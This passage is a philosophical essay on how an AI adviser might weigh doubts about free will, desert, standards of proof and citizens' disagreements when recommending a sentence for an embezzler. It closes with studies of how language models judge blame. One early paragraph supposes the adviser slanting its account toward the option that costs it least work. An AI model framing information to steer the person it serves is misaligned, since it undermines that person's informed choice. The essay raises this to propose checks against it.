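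The written recommendation may show this error by using "deserves" in a sense Ruth would not recognise, or by listing her as supporting a sentence without saying what she believed about Dana's decision. The auditor could also rerun the case with each of the other treatments. If the sentence changes and the recommendation never mentioned that the adviser had chosen a treatment, the adviser has hidden something Ruth needed to know.

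Telling her also creates a risk. Demski warns that an AI whose job is to satisfy people's values has an incentive to make those values easier to satisfy. Of the three treatments, dropping the claim requires the least work from the adviser, because it no longer has to investigate whether Dana's decision was open. The adviser might therefore describe the consequence argument at length and mention Omar's condition in a single sentence. Ruth could guard against this by asking Omar and Ines to explain their own views, and by checking whether her answer changes when she hears them in a different order.

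The adviser can keep its explanation to Ruth short. It should say that she supported prison because she believed Dana's decision was open, explain why it doubts this and how strongly, and describe what would happen to Dana under each treatment. It should add that she may reject all three. If Ruth hasn't decided by the time the recommendation is due, the adviser should report her as undecided rather than count her as a vote for prison.

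## How sure one must be before punishing

The adviser has to recommend something, even though it may never learn whether Dana's decision to embezzle was open and can't settle whether Ruth, Omar or Ines is right about what desert requires. If it recommends prison and Dana deserves nothing, she suffers for no good reason. If it recommends leniency and she deserves prison, then by Ruth's and Omar's standards she gets away with a serious wrong. How sure the adviser needs to be before recommending prison depends on how bad each mistake is.

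### The epistemic argument

Several philosophers argue that doubt about free will is enough to rule out retributive punishment, even if people do have free will. This is the epistemic argument. Derk Pereboom gave an early version, and Benjamin Vilhauer argued that the state may punish people because they deserve it only if it is beyond reasonable doubt that they have free will. Caruso (2020), in *Justice without Retribution*, sets out the argument in five steps:

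1. Legal punishment harms people, so its justification must meet a high standard. If there is a significant probability that the justification is unsound, the punishment is, on the face of it, seriously wrong.
2. Retributivists justify punishment by assuming that wrongdoers are morally responsible and deserve, in the basic sense, to suffer.
3. If the case for that assumption does not meet the high standard, retributive punishment is, on the face of it, seriously wrong.
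4. Libertarian and compatibilist defences of the assumption both face powerful objections that remain unresolved, so they fall far short of the standard.
5. Therefore retributive punishment is unjustified.

Caruso is a sceptic, but you don't have to be one to accept the argument. Omar could think compatibilism is probably true and still agree with every step, as long as he admits a fair chance that he is wrong.

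Step 1 draws on ordinary practice. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while someone who sues for money only has to show that the claim is probably true. An editor who gets a tip that could end a public figure's career also ought to check it before printing it. Philosophers in a seminar can defend whichever theory of free will seems most likely, because a wrong answer there harms nobody. Caruso thinks that anyone who relies on the same theory to imprison people needs much stronger grounds.

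In Daily Philosophy's *Retributivism and Uncertainty*, Sofia Jeppsson aims the argument only at harsh retributivism. Its supporters must claim that people are morally responsible, that criminal justice should give wrongdoers what they deserve, and that many crimes deserve harsh punishment. Philosophers who know all the arguments still disagree about each claim. Jeppsson compares them to two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and get $45 and $47. If neither has reason to think the other is worse at arithmetic, both should become less sure. The friends can check with a phone, but philosophers have no instrument for measuring desert, so their doubt remains. A retributivist who thinks Dana deserves only to feel guilty could accept this argument.

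### Nine propositions at 95%

Free will is only one of the things a retributivist has to be sure about. Kolber (2018), in *Punishment and Moral Risk*, lists nine propositions that a typical retributivist must believe before punishing anyone:

1. People ordinarily have free will and meet the other requirements of moral responsibility.
2. Those who commit serious wrongs deserve to be punished or to suffer.
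3. It is possible and practical to learn enough about a defendant's past to judge what she deserves.
4. The state may justly punish, and may make citizens support the institutions that do it.
5. This defendant did what she is accused of.
6. What she did was morally wrong.
7. The police and the courts treated her fairly enough.
8. The costs of punishing her do not greatly outweigh the benefit of giving her what she deserves.
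9. Punishment should be proportional, and hers is, or at least is not disproportional.

Scholars often equate proof beyond reasonable doubt with 90% or 95% confidence. A retributivist has to meet that standard for all nine propositions together. If the propositions are independent, someone who is 95% sure of each should be only about 63% sure that all nine are true (0.95 to the ninth power). Confidence of 99% in each gives 91% overall, and 90% in each gives 39%. To be 95% sure of the whole list, a retributivist would need to be about 99.5% sure of each proposition.

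The legal scholar Larry Solum objected that the propositions are not independent. Dependence can change the result a good deal. Suppose Ruth is 95% sure that Dana took the money and 95% sure that the police treated Dana fairly. If these are independent, she should be about 90% sure of both. But if she thinks either could be false only if the police planted evidence against an innocent Dana, she has one doubt rather than two, and she can be 95% sure of both. With nine propositions at 95% each, the probability that all are true can range from 55%, if no two could be false together, to 95%, if all the doubts coincide.

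Kolber replies that he ensures independence by asking readers to rate each proposition on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. This doesn't strictly make the propositions independent, but it does make multiplying the ratings correct, because the probability that several claims are all true is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. So 63% is right for anyone who gives every proposition 95% after making those assumptions. The dependence does affect what the ratings should be, however. Once Ruth assumes that Dana took the money, she has no remaining reason to suspect the police, and should rate their fairness at 100%. Solum's objection therefore doesn't show that multiplying is wrong, but it does give a reason to expect some ratings above 95%.

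The list may also be too long. Mary Sigler points out in *Humility, Not Doubt* that retributivists generally do not need to assess a person's whole life or weigh the costs of punishment against its benefits. Without propositions 3 and 8, seven remain, and multiplying seven ratings of 95% gives about 70%.

But 95% is a generous rating for some of the rest. Kolber thinks proportionality may be the most doubtful. People in different cultures largely agree that sexual assault deserves more punishment than petty theft, but not on how much either deserves. He quotes figures from around 1999 showing that offenders served an average of five months in the Netherlands, 29 in the United States and 140 in Colombia. Presumably, at least two of these countries punished offenders far more or far less than they deserved.

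### A threshold for Dana

In Dana's case, the adviser can group these doubts by theory of free will. For each theory, it needs to estimate how likely the theory is to be true, and how likely Dana is to deserve prison if it is. The numbers below are invented.

| View | Credence in the view | Chance that Dana deserves prison if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
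| Libertarianism | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Scepticism | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.61 |

The 0.9 is below 1 because Dana may not have taken the money, she may not have understood what she was doing, or prison may be too harsh. The 0.8 is lower because a libertarian also requires that her decision, or an earlier one that shaped her, was undetermined.

On these numbers, Dana probably deserves prison. To find out whether "probably" is good enough, let *p* be the probability that she deserves it, and suppose that punishing her undeservedly would be *k* times as bad as failing to give her a punishment she deserves. The expected cost of punishing her is then (1 − *p*) × *k*, and the expected cost of not punishing her is *p*. Punishing has the lower expected cost only if

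*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1)

If undeserved punishment is ten times as bad as failing to punish someone who deserves it, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91, and the adviser should not recommend prison. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the adviser should recommend prison. The recommendation changes when *k* is about 1.6, so the adviser does not need an exact value. Anyone who thinks a year of undeserved prison is at least twice as bad as failing to impose a deserved year should oppose prison for Dana.

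The figure of ten comes from William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Kolber warns that such a ratio does not automatically translate into a standard of proof, because the number of guilty people who escape for each innocent person convicted also depends on how good the evidence is and how many defendants are guilty. If nearly every case were clear-cut, a court could demand 91% confidence and still free hardly anyone who was guilty. In the formula, ten is only a measure of how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one.

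The formula also explains the lower standard in civil courts. If a court wrongly orders Dana to repay $1,000, she loses $1,000, and if it wrongly refuses, her employer loses the same amount. So *k* is about 1, and the claim only has to be more likely true than false.

No further evidence about Dana could raise her case above the 0.91 threshold. Suppose the adviser became certain that she deserves prison if either compatibilism or libertarianism is true. The total would rise only to 0.7, because the adviser would still have a credence of 0.3 in scepticism. That credence would have to fall below 1/11, or about 9%, before any defendant's case could exceed the threshold.

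The adviser can't get these credences from a survey, because the share of philosophers who favour a view doesn't show how confident they are in it. In the 2020 survey, 59% favoured compatibilism, but the share might have been 100% if every philosopher had been only 60% sure of it. Kolber shows that the share also depends greatly on how one counts the answers. In the previous survey, only about 35% gave an answer that showed straightforward confidence in free will, but 88% neither denied it nor leaned towards denying it. He mentions both figures as possible rough proxies but warns against relying on either.

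### Whether retributivism implies a threshold

The formula needs a value for *k*, which retributivism alone does not supply. Emad Atiq makes a similar point in his reply to Kolber, *What Unconditional Credence in Individual Desert Claims Does Retributivism Require?* Atiq defends the view that it is wrong to punish someone who does not deserve it. This rule does not set how sure anyone must be that the punishment is deserved. If Sam in fact deserves his punishment, a judge who was only 60% sure of that has not broken the rule.

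Atiq also argues that we can't find the threshold in the standard of proof at trials. A jury has to be sure that Dana took the money, but nobody asks it whether people have free will. The practice therefore shows, at most, that the state should be very confident that she deserves punishment *if* people have free will. There are good reasons to treat the two questions differently. For example, to deter embezzlers, courts have to convict people who really embezzled, whether or not people have free will.

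Atiq thinks retributivists absolutely forbid only *knowingly* punishing someone who does not deserve it, because that treats the person as a mere means. He considers it less serious to impose a risk of undeserved punishment. One objection is that a state that punishes thousands of people, each with an even chance of deserving it, can be certain that some do not. He compares this to distributing a vaccine that will certainly kill a few people in a large population. Distributing it can be right when nobody can know who they will be, but it is wrong to give the vaccine to someone it is known to kill.

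Kolber objects by imagining a policy that would save a million lives a year but send 100 more innocent people to prison for life. He asks whether Atiq's retributivist would refuse an offer to hear their names. Atiq replies that refusing would mean choosing to be ignorant, whereas no inquiry would now reveal which prisoners are undeserving.

The vaccine is a poor model for doubt about free will because errors about who deserves punishment may not be independent, as Atiq mentions in a note. If scepticism is true, none of the next hundred embezzlers deserves prison, and if it is false, most of them may. So the adviser is not certain that any of them will suffer undeservedly on account of free will, which helps Atiq's argument. But by its estimate, there is a 30% chance that all of them will, and few people would approve a vaccine with a 30% chance of killing everyone who took it.

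Atiq is right that the threshold needs a further premise. He proposes weighing the risk of undeserved punishment against other things, including the prevention of crime. He suggests that punishing murderers might carry a 50% risk of undeserved harm, while not punishing them might carry a 90% risk of harm to future victims. This comparison gives little support for imprisoning Dana, since she can hardly embezzle again without access to an account. Atiq adds that he would always choose humane quarantine over harsh sentences. He and Kolber disagree about what retributivism implies, but neither gives the adviser much reason to lock her up.

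### Degrees of confidence in moral claims

Sigler rejects the calculation altogether, as a kind of category mistake. A video recording might show that Dana took the money, but no test could show that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. People defend moral claims by argument, and by seeing how well those claims fit with their other beliefs. Sigler also denies that disagreement is evidence against a moral claim. If people disagree about whether they saw a spaceship, we have reason to doubt the sighting, because we expect competent observers to agree about what is in front of them. She thinks Kolber needs an argument that moral truth works the same way.

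Kolber says that his argument does not depend on exact numbers, and that "somewhat confident" is a precise enough answer. He adds that if nobody could estimate confidence in moral claims even roughly, that would only make punishment harder to defend. In that case, if Dana asked how sure the state is that she deserves prison, the state would have to answer that it had no idea.

Ruth can't test the claim that torturing children is wrong, but she is surer of it than she is that embezzlers deserve prison, and the argument seems to need only a comparison like this. Sigler's objection is a good reason not to take the second decimal place in 0.61 seriously. Her point about disagreement also weakens Jeppsson's analogy, since the friends at the restaurant know that their bill has one correct total. But the adviser acts for three people and has no grounds for assuming that Ruth judges desert better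 than Ines does, so it cannot simply adopt Ruth's confidence.

Someone might be unsure about free will but quite sure that a particular wrongdoer deserves blame. Flanders (2018), in *How Much Certainty Do We Need to Punish?*, imagines a conversation between two law professors after one walks into the other and spills his coffee. The careless professor says that determinism might be true. The other admits that it might, but he has no doubt that the careless professor owes him an apology. He is just as sure that Bernie Madoff deserves to suffer for cheating investors out of their savings.

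The careless professor says the stakes matter. It is fine to blame someone over a cup of coffee on grounds too weak for a prison sentence. Some of the certainty about Madoff may also come from anger at him, given the earlier finding that people see more free will in immoral acts.

### The charge of a double standard

Solum also accused Kolber of applying a double standard. Kolber thinks consequentialists, who justify punishment by its results, can go on punishing despite their own doubts. Many philosophers reject consequentialism, and it is uncertain how well prison deters or reforms anyone.

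Kolber replies that consequentialists risk doing serious harm whichever way they decide, because they may lock up someone harmless or release someone who goes on to hurt others. Their uncertainty is therefore not mainly a reason for leniency, as it is for most retributivists, who think it is far worse to punish the undeserving than to spare the deserving. In the formula, a consequentialist's *k* may be close to 1, while a typical retributivist's is 10 or more. Kolber adds that consequentialists need not believe that prison works well, and that if it works badly, they should use it less.

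Flanders answers that retributivists also object to failing to punish, because justice is then not done. He quotes the widow of a police officer in St Louis, who was angry that prosecutors would not seek the death penalty. She said the killer's family would be able to visit him in prison, while she had to visit her husband in a grave. Flanders opposes the death penalty, but he thinks a retributivist has to take this kind of injustice into account.

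The formula already counts this cost, because *k* weighs undeserved punishment against it. A retributivist who thinks the two are nearly equally bad could set *k* at 1.2, which gives a threshold of about 0.55, and send Dana to prison. But it would be odd for her to care much less about undeserved punishment when the doubt is about free will than when it is about who took the money. If she used the same threshold for both, she would have to convict people who were only 55% likely to be guilty. Jeppsson says a court system run on nearly this principle would be a nightmare.

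Kolber's consequentialist, who cares only about results, doesn't clearly have a case for imprisoning Dana either. A year in prison would certainly harm her, while sparing one bookkeeper would rarely change what other bookkeepers do. If so, the harm of imprisoning her is not balanced by the harm of sparing her.

In *Against Legal Punishment*, Hanna extends the argument to punishment for any purpose. He argues that it may be permissible only if the person acted freely and culpably and has lost the usual right not to be harmed. Someone who was 99% sure of each of six independent conditions would be only 94.1% sure that all six held, and so could have a reasonable doubt about the full set even if they had none about any single condition. A consequentialist might say that some of these conditions don't matter. Hanna replies that she can't be certain of that, and that the chance that they do matter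 adds to the risk. He concludes that punishment is unjustified, at least wherever the state has to prove lawbreaking beyond reasonable doubt. He notes that defenders of alternatives would have offenders compensate their victims and would confine the especially dangerous ones without punishing them.

### Holding quarantine to the same standard

If these doubts rule out punishment, they might also rule out whatever replaces it. Caruso thinks his quarantine model, under which the state detains offenders only to protect others, can meet a lower standard. In his view it isn't punishment, and the harm it does to offenders is foreseen but not intended.

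Shaw (2021), in *The Epistemic Argument Against Retributivism*, accepts the argument against retributivism but not this exemption. A detained person loses his freedom, and perhaps his job and his marriage, whether or not officials call it punishment. Shaw also doubts that the harm is unintended. She borrows a case in which explorers can escape from a cave only by blowing up a man stuck in the entrance. They can hardly say they meant to blow him to bits but not to kill him. Similarly, officials who mean to detain someone for ten years mean to take away his liberty, and losing it is a harm.

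Shaw (2024), in *Expanding The Scope of The Epistemic Argument to Cover Nonpunitive Incapacitation*, points out two awkward results of the exemption. A retributivist would have to justify a small fine beyond reasonable doubt, while Caruso could detain a dangerous person for decades on weaker grounds. And if humane, non-punitive detention needs less justification, it is hard to see why a court should still require proof of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, as Caruso thinks it should. Shaw concludes that the standard depends largely on how severe a measure is.

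Hanna partly disagrees. He notes that civil courts sometimes impose harms as serious as criminal punishments on weaker evidence, and he thinks punishment is special partly because it is meant to harm and carries a unique stigma. But he agrees that more severe harms need stronger justification, so he could not approve of decades of detention on a balance of probabilities.

Shaw expects quarantine to pass the test. People who disagree about free will can still agree that the state may stop a murderer from killing again. Harming him to deter others is harder to justify, because that uses him to remove a danger he did not create. She compares a walker who snaps off a branch that is about to poke her in the eye with one who uses the branch as a tool to reach something. Imprisoning Dana to frighten other bookkeepers would similarly use her as a tool.

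The state would not have to prove that an offender was certain to reoffend. Shaw says that if pressing a button carried a 10% risk of destroying the world, stopping people from pressing it would clearly be justified. The same reasoning supports detaining a murderer but only banning Dana from handling money, since the ban would be enough to protect others.

### Sanctions that all three citizens can accept

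Shaw proposes what she calls a convergence requirement, under which the state should punish someone only if the main theories of punishment sufficiently agree that doing so is appropriate. The requirement provides a "theoretical safety net", because if one justification turns out to be wrong, another may still hold.

Suppose the adviser is 61% sure that Dana deserves a ban from handling other people's money, and 90% sure that protecting others justifies one. If the two justifications were independent, the chance that both fail would be 0.39 × 0.1, so the adviser could be about 96% sure that at least one holds. The true figure is somewhat lower because they are not quite independent, since both fail if Dana never took the money. The second justification adds little to the case for prison. If the adviser is only 5% sure that anyone's safety requires prison, its confidence rises from 61% to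 about 63%.

The table applies this to five sanctions, on the assumption that a court has established the theft.

| Sanction | Why Ruth and Omar could accept it | Why Ines could accept it | Grounds that all three share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaying the money | The employer is owed it | The employer is owed it | Yes |
| A ban from handling other people's money | It protects others, and she deserves at least that | It protects others | Yes, while the risk lasts |
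| A public finding that she stole and that it was wrong | It is true, and it recognises the wrong | It is true, and it may help her to change | Yes |
| A fine on top of repayment | She deserves it | Only if it does enough good | No |
| A year in prison | She deserves it | She could not, since a ban is enough | No |

The first three sanctions need different amounts of proof. Repayment would require only that Dana probably took the money, since a mistake would cost either side the same amount. A ban could end a bookkeeper's career, so by Shaw's reasoning it needs strong evidence of both the theft and a continuing risk, and someone should review it regularly. A public finding can ruin a reputation, so the court must be sure of the facts, but it need not take a view on free will.

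All three citizens could support imprisoning Dana if she posed a danger that a ban could not prevent. Suppose she had stabbed Eli when he exposed her and was threatening to do it again. Even if Ruth came to doubt that the attack was an open choice, she could still support detaining Dana to protect him. On those grounds, the state would have to release Dana once the danger had passed, and could not make her detention harsher than Eli's safety required.

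## Combining the claims of people who disagree

Ruth, Omar and Ines can all accept repayment, a ban from handling other people's money and a public finding of guilt. They still disagree about prison, and the adviser has to give one recommendation. Prison would win a vote by two to one, but Ruth and Omar support it for different reasons, and economists have argued that this kind of agreement can be misleading.

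### Spurious unanimity

Welfare economics relies heavily on the Pareto principle, under which society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that the principle fails when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. He calls this spurious unanimity.

Mongin imagines a poor country with old traditions that could build a bridge to a richer, rapidly modernising neighbour. Some of its people want to modernise, and think the bridge will end the old way of life. The rest love the old way of life, and think the bridge will only make it a little more convenient. Everyone wants the bridge, but the two groups can't both be right about what it will do. Mongin thinks an international organisation should not fund the bridge just because everyone in the country wants it.

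*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and losing at −5, so he will want to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%. The two men can't both be right, because their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%. If they agreed on the odds, at least one of them would not want to fight.

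Mongin argues that an outside observer needs a reason to rank one option above another, and that a preference alone isn't one. People might all want a bridge without having thought about how it would redirect trade. The observer therefore has to look at people's reasons, and conflicting reasons don't add up to a case for or against the bridge. Gilboa and colleagues likewise say only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that it shouldn't take place.

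Suppose Omar thinks there is a 10% chance that Dana's decision was open, and Ruth thinks there is a 90% chance. If Ruth adopted Omar's belief, she would lose most of her reason to support prison. If Omar adopted Ruth's values, he would lose most of his reason too, because he thinks the theft was probably inevitable. They agree about prison only because they disagree about both whether the decision was open and how much that matters, and the two disagreements cancel out.

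Their agreement has more substance than the duellists'. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes that a unanimous preference should count only if there is some belief that would justify it for each person if they all held it. The duellists fail this test because no single estimate of the odds would make both want to fight. Ruth and Omar pass, since both would support prison if they were sure that Dana's decision was open. But they would pass even if that belief were false and Omar didn't hold it.

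Mongin acknowledges that whether agreement is spurious also depends on how one describes people's reasons. Ruth and Omar would both say that Dana knew stealing was wrong and did it anyway. Omar considers that a complete reason to punish her, but Ruth considers it only part of one.

### Combining beliefs and values separately

The adviser could work out one set of beliefs and one set of values for the whole group and use both to compare the options, instead of counting votes. In the duel, averaging the two men's beliefs gives each an even chance of winning. Whoever wins, one man gets 1 and the other gets −5, an average of −2. Calling off the duel gives 0, so the group should prefer to call it off, even though both men want to fight.

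Earlier results made this look hopeless. They assume that society's preferences must be as coherent as a rational individual's and must follow every unanimous preference. When people differ in both beliefs and values, sometimes society can meet these requirements only by taking its beliefs or its values from one person, and sometimes it cannot meet them at all. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler require society to follow unanimous preferences only in choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities. They prove that society's values must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' values, and its beliefs a weighted average of their beliefs. The theorem does not determine the weights. If Ines agrees with Omar that there is a 10% chance that Dana's decision was open, equal weights give the group a credence of about 0.37.

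This procedure requires the adviser to separate beliefs from values. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* argues for treating them differently because tastes can't be wrong, whereas people with incompatible beliefs can't all be right. That is plausible for a preference between wine and beer, but Ines and Ruth each think the other is making a moral mistake about the suffering of wrongdoers, not just expressing a different taste.

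Mongin also doubts that averaging beliefs is always rational. In his example, an urn contains very few white balls, say one in a hundred. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls in total, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a white ball thinks the other person almost certainly drew a black one, so she answers 1%. If both answer 1%, the average is also 1%. But the observer can work out that both drew white, so the total is certainly even.

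*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) describes a similar problem, called complementary ignorance, for the restricted Pareto condition. People may agree on a probability only because each has information that the others lack. This could easily happen in Dana's case. If Ruth has read half of a blackmailer's email and Omar the other half, each might think it unlikely that anyone forced Dana to steal, although the two halves together would prove that someone did. The citizens should therefore share what they know about Dana before the adviser combines their estimates. Sharing will help less with whether her decision was open, because none of them has private evidence about that.

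### Three sanctions and three citizens

The adviser is choosing between a long prison sentence (A), a short prison sentence with repayment (B), and repayment with supervision (C). The table gives invented values for each.

| | A: long prison | B: short prison and repayment | C: repayment and supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection, to each citizen | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Desert, to Ruth | 20 | 6 | 0 |
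| Desert, to Omar | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Undeserved harm, to Ines | −8 | −3 | 0 |

Protection is worth the same to all three citizens, which gives the other numbers a common unit. Ruth's 20 means she cares ten times as much about Dana getting a long sentence she deserves as about the protection it provides. Omar gives the long sentence only 2 because he thinks it is out of proportion to embezzlement.

Ruth's and Omar's desert values count only if their conditions for desert hold, so the adviser multiplies each value by a credence. Ruth is 90% sure that her condition holds, and the adviser is 95% sure that Omar's does. The total for A is then

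(3 × 2) + (0.9 × 20) + (0.95 × 2) − 8 = 17.9

The same calculation gives 17.1 for B and 9.95 for C, so A wins narrowly. The adviser could instead replace Ruth's credence with its own, which is 0.2, or move her claim to Omar's condition and use 0.95 for both. Or it could keep her credence of 0.9 but rescale each citizen's scores so that their favourite option gets 1 and their least favourite gets 0.

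Rescaling changes Ruth's scores for A, B and C from 20, 8.4 and 3 to 1, 0.32 and 0. Omar's change from 3.9, 8.7 and 3.95 to 0, 1 and 0.01, and Ines's change from −6, 0 and 3 to 0, 0.67 and 1.

| Method | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's own credence | 17.9 | 17.1 | 9.95 | A |
| The adviser's credence | 3.9 | 12.9 | 9.95 | B |
| Ruth's claim moved to Omar's condition | 18.9 | 17.4 | 9.95 | A |
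| Ruth's own credence, with rescaled scores | 1.00 | 1.98 | 1.01 | B |

The adviser's choice of method decides whether Dana gets a long sentence or a short one, because the facts about her and what the citizens said are the same across these rows.

### Choosing a method

If the adviser uses Ruth's own credence, she can recognise the result as her view, and the adviser doesn't have to take sides on free will. But Ruth's confidence doesn't make the long sentence any better by her own standard, and the method gives more weight to the claims of overconfident people. It favours A over B only if the credence is above about 0.84, so if anger had raised Ruth's credence from 0.8 to 0.9, it would have changed the recommendation.

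The adviser's credence is the better one to use if the adviser has better evidence, or weighs it better, by standards that Ruth accepts. She may reasonably reject those standards, since a figure of 0.2 would rest on disputed philosophy as well as disputed physics. But the adviser doesn't have to defend that exact figure, because B wins at any credence below 0.84, including the group average of 0.37. Even a credence of zero, which has the same effect as dropping Ruth's claim, leaves B ahead of C by 11.7 to 9.95.

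The adviser can move Ruth's claim to Omar's condition only if she consents, and should then ask her for new numbers. She might decide that people can deserve punishment for inevitable acts, but care less about whether they receive it. If her desert values fell by 12%, B would win.

Rescaling gives every citizen the same influence, so nobody gains by feeling more strongly or pretending to. *Bayesian social aggregation* cites a result by Brandl that supports adding up values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the example, B wins after rescaling under all three treatments of Ruth's claim. But rescaling also hides real differences in how much people care. Ruth's best and worst options are 3 points apart with the adviser's credence and 17 apart with her own, and rescaling turns both gaps into 1.

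A more serious problem is that rescaled totals depend on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds life in prison, which Ruth scores at 10, Omar at −40 and Ines at −60. It is nobody's favourite and comes last. But because Omar and Ines score it so low, their rescaled scores for the other three options are now close together, and their preferences among those options hardly affect the totals. The new totals are 2.76 for A, 2.27 for B and 1.90 for C, so A wins. Anyone who wanted a long sentence would therefore have a reason to propose an extreme one. To prevent this, the adviser should settle the list before it asks for scores, and include only sanctions that a court could lawfully impose.

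The citizens could also vote on each pair of options. Omar and Ines prefer B to A, and Ruth and Omar prefer B to C, so B wins without any adding up. Ruth would still prefer B to C if her credence were 0.2.

However, the example leaves out the harm to Dana if she does not deserve her sentence, which Ruth and Omar probably care about. Suppose each of them counts this harm as Ines does, multiplied by the chance that their own condition fails. If we use Ruth's own credence, A's lead over B then shrinks from 0.8 to 0.05. If we use the adviser's credence, Ruth now prefers C to B, so C wins the vote, and B leads C by only 0.4 in the totals.

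This makes A hard to defend unless Ruth's confidence is well founded, while the choice between B and C is close. Adding up scores also allows other considerations to outweigh the risk of undeserved prison. An adviser that first set a confidence threshold strict enough to rule out prison would be left with C.

### Whether strong desert values need a limit

If Ruth valued the long sentence at 1,000 instead of 20, A would win even if the adviser were only 2% sure that Ruth's condition held. Few people feel that strongly about embezzlement, but some care very strongly that people they consider evil get what they deserve.

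In an online survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, researchers asked about eternal punishment. They analysed the answers of the 1,084 who passed checks on attention, honesty and consistency. They counted respondents as consistent supporters only if they agreed that people should create a hell in which everyone evil suffers terribly for ever if there isn't one already, said that the worst people should feel unbearable pain for ever, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserves such pain. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11–14% met all three conditions, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

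These figures are uncertain. The questions were abstract, and someone hurrying through a paid survey might agree with a statement about punishing evil people just to express disapproval of evil. In Pakistan, 51% agreed with the statement about hell, but only 10.5% also gave the other two answers. Only 13% of the original Pakistani sample had passed the checks. The samples weren't representative of their countries, and the translations may have differed in meaning. The questions didn't mention free will, so the answers don't show whether these people would still want eternal punishment if they thought nobody chooses evil freely.

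Even if the true share is much smaller, one such person would be enough to break a method that simply adds up values. If he values each further year of an evil person's pain as much as the last, he places unlimited value on endless pain. Multiplying that value by a tiny credence leaves it unlimited, so his claim would outweigh the objections of any number of other people.

A large number of moderate people can cause a similar problem. With the adviser's credence of 0.2, each additional citizen who shares Ruth's views adds 6 to the total for A and 4.2 to the total for B. If six more such citizens joined, A would win, even though Dana would have done nothing worse.

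A retributivist can reply that both problems come from confusing what Dana deserves with how strongly other people feel about it. Most retributivists think punishment must be proportional to the wrong. On this view, Dana deserves some particular sentence, and anything beyond it is undeserved harm, however many people want it. Nobody could deserve endless pain for a finite wrong. The desert claim therefore already includes a limit, and the adviser doesn't need to impose another. Omar's values fit this view, since they rise from 1 for supervision to 6 for a short sentence and then fall to 2 for a long one.

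This is a good defence of Omar, and shows that the survey is not an argument against retributivism itself. But people who want the worst wrongdoers to suffer for ever presumably consider that proportional. How much the principle of proportionality restrains people depends on what they think is proportional.

So the adviser still needs a limit that does not depend on citizens' restraint. It can exclude torture and endless punishment before anyone gives a score, then cap how much any one value can add or subtract. With a cap of 10 and Ruth's own credence, A would score 8.9 and B 17.1. The same cap should apply to opponents of punishment, or someone who scored every prison sentence at −1,000 could veto all of them. Ruth might object that 20 was her honest answer, and that a cap of 20 would have let A win. She would be right that choosing the cap is a moral decision, so the adviser should explain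 the cap to the citizens and get their agreement before it knows whom the cap will affect.

### How language models judge blame and punishment

If the adviser is a language model, its own judgments may affect the result before it adds up the numbers, for example when it turns what Omar says into a 6. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested how such models judge blame, credit and punishment, but none concerned free will.

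In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models stories about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has harmed his health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs. Seven of the models answered both with and without extended reasoning. On a five-point scale of how responsible this patient was for his behaviour, the models averaged 4.43, and people in an earlier study averaged 4.42. But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the other patient, compared with 9.4% of answers from reasoning models and 24.7% from the rest. Most models preferred to choose at random, and they rated letting the patient's behaviour decide as much more unfair than people did.

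When reasoning models rated the patient highly responsible but still chose at random, their written reasoning usually mentioned the responsibility and then set it aside in favor of equal treatment. An adviser with this tendency could agree with Ruth that Dana is responsible but give what Dana deserves less weight than Ruth does. Hosseini and colleagues do not say the models are wrong, and refusing someone a kidney differs from punishing them.

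In some games about money, GPT models punished very unfair divisions more often than people did, according to *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025). DeepSeek-v3 punished unfair divisions at a high rate almost regardless of the cost, while Qwen-2.5 punished little. *Outraged AI* (2025) likewise concludes that models give emotion priority over cost when they enforce fairness. An AI adviser therefore may not be lenient about other questions, even though models were lenient about kidneys.

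Anger can also change a model's judgments. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers induced anger in models and asked them about cases of negligence. When the models reasoned before answering, anger tended to make them assign more blame and recommend harsher punishment, as it does in people. Without reasoning, the effect could weaken, disappear or reverse.

The test closest to Eli's case is about a doctor who either keeps quiet about fraudulent billing or reports it. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) compared five models with two groups of people, all using a six-point scale. In the main comparison, people rated the doctor's character 1.23 points higher if he reported the fraud, and all five models rated it higher too. But people did not think the doctor who reported it was any keener to help others,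 and they suspected him of more hostility towards his colleagues. The models rated his wish to help others between 0.65 and 3.52 points higher, and did not consistently suspect him of more hostility.

A model and a citizen could therefore agree that Eli deserves praise but disagree about why he came forward, much as Ruth and Omar agree about prison for different reasons. If evidence emerged that Eli had wanted Dana's job, the citizen might withdraw her praise, and a model that seemed to share her view might not predict this. Wu and Dreher found that in four of the five models, hostile motives were less strongly connected to judgments of character than they were in people.

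In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues asked three models to assign responsibility and reward in a joint task. The models based their answers on what each participant had actually contributed. An adviser that did the same might overlook the argument that Noor would have reported the fraud if she had been in Eli's position. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) reports that models gave members of marginalised groups less credit for success and more blame for failure.

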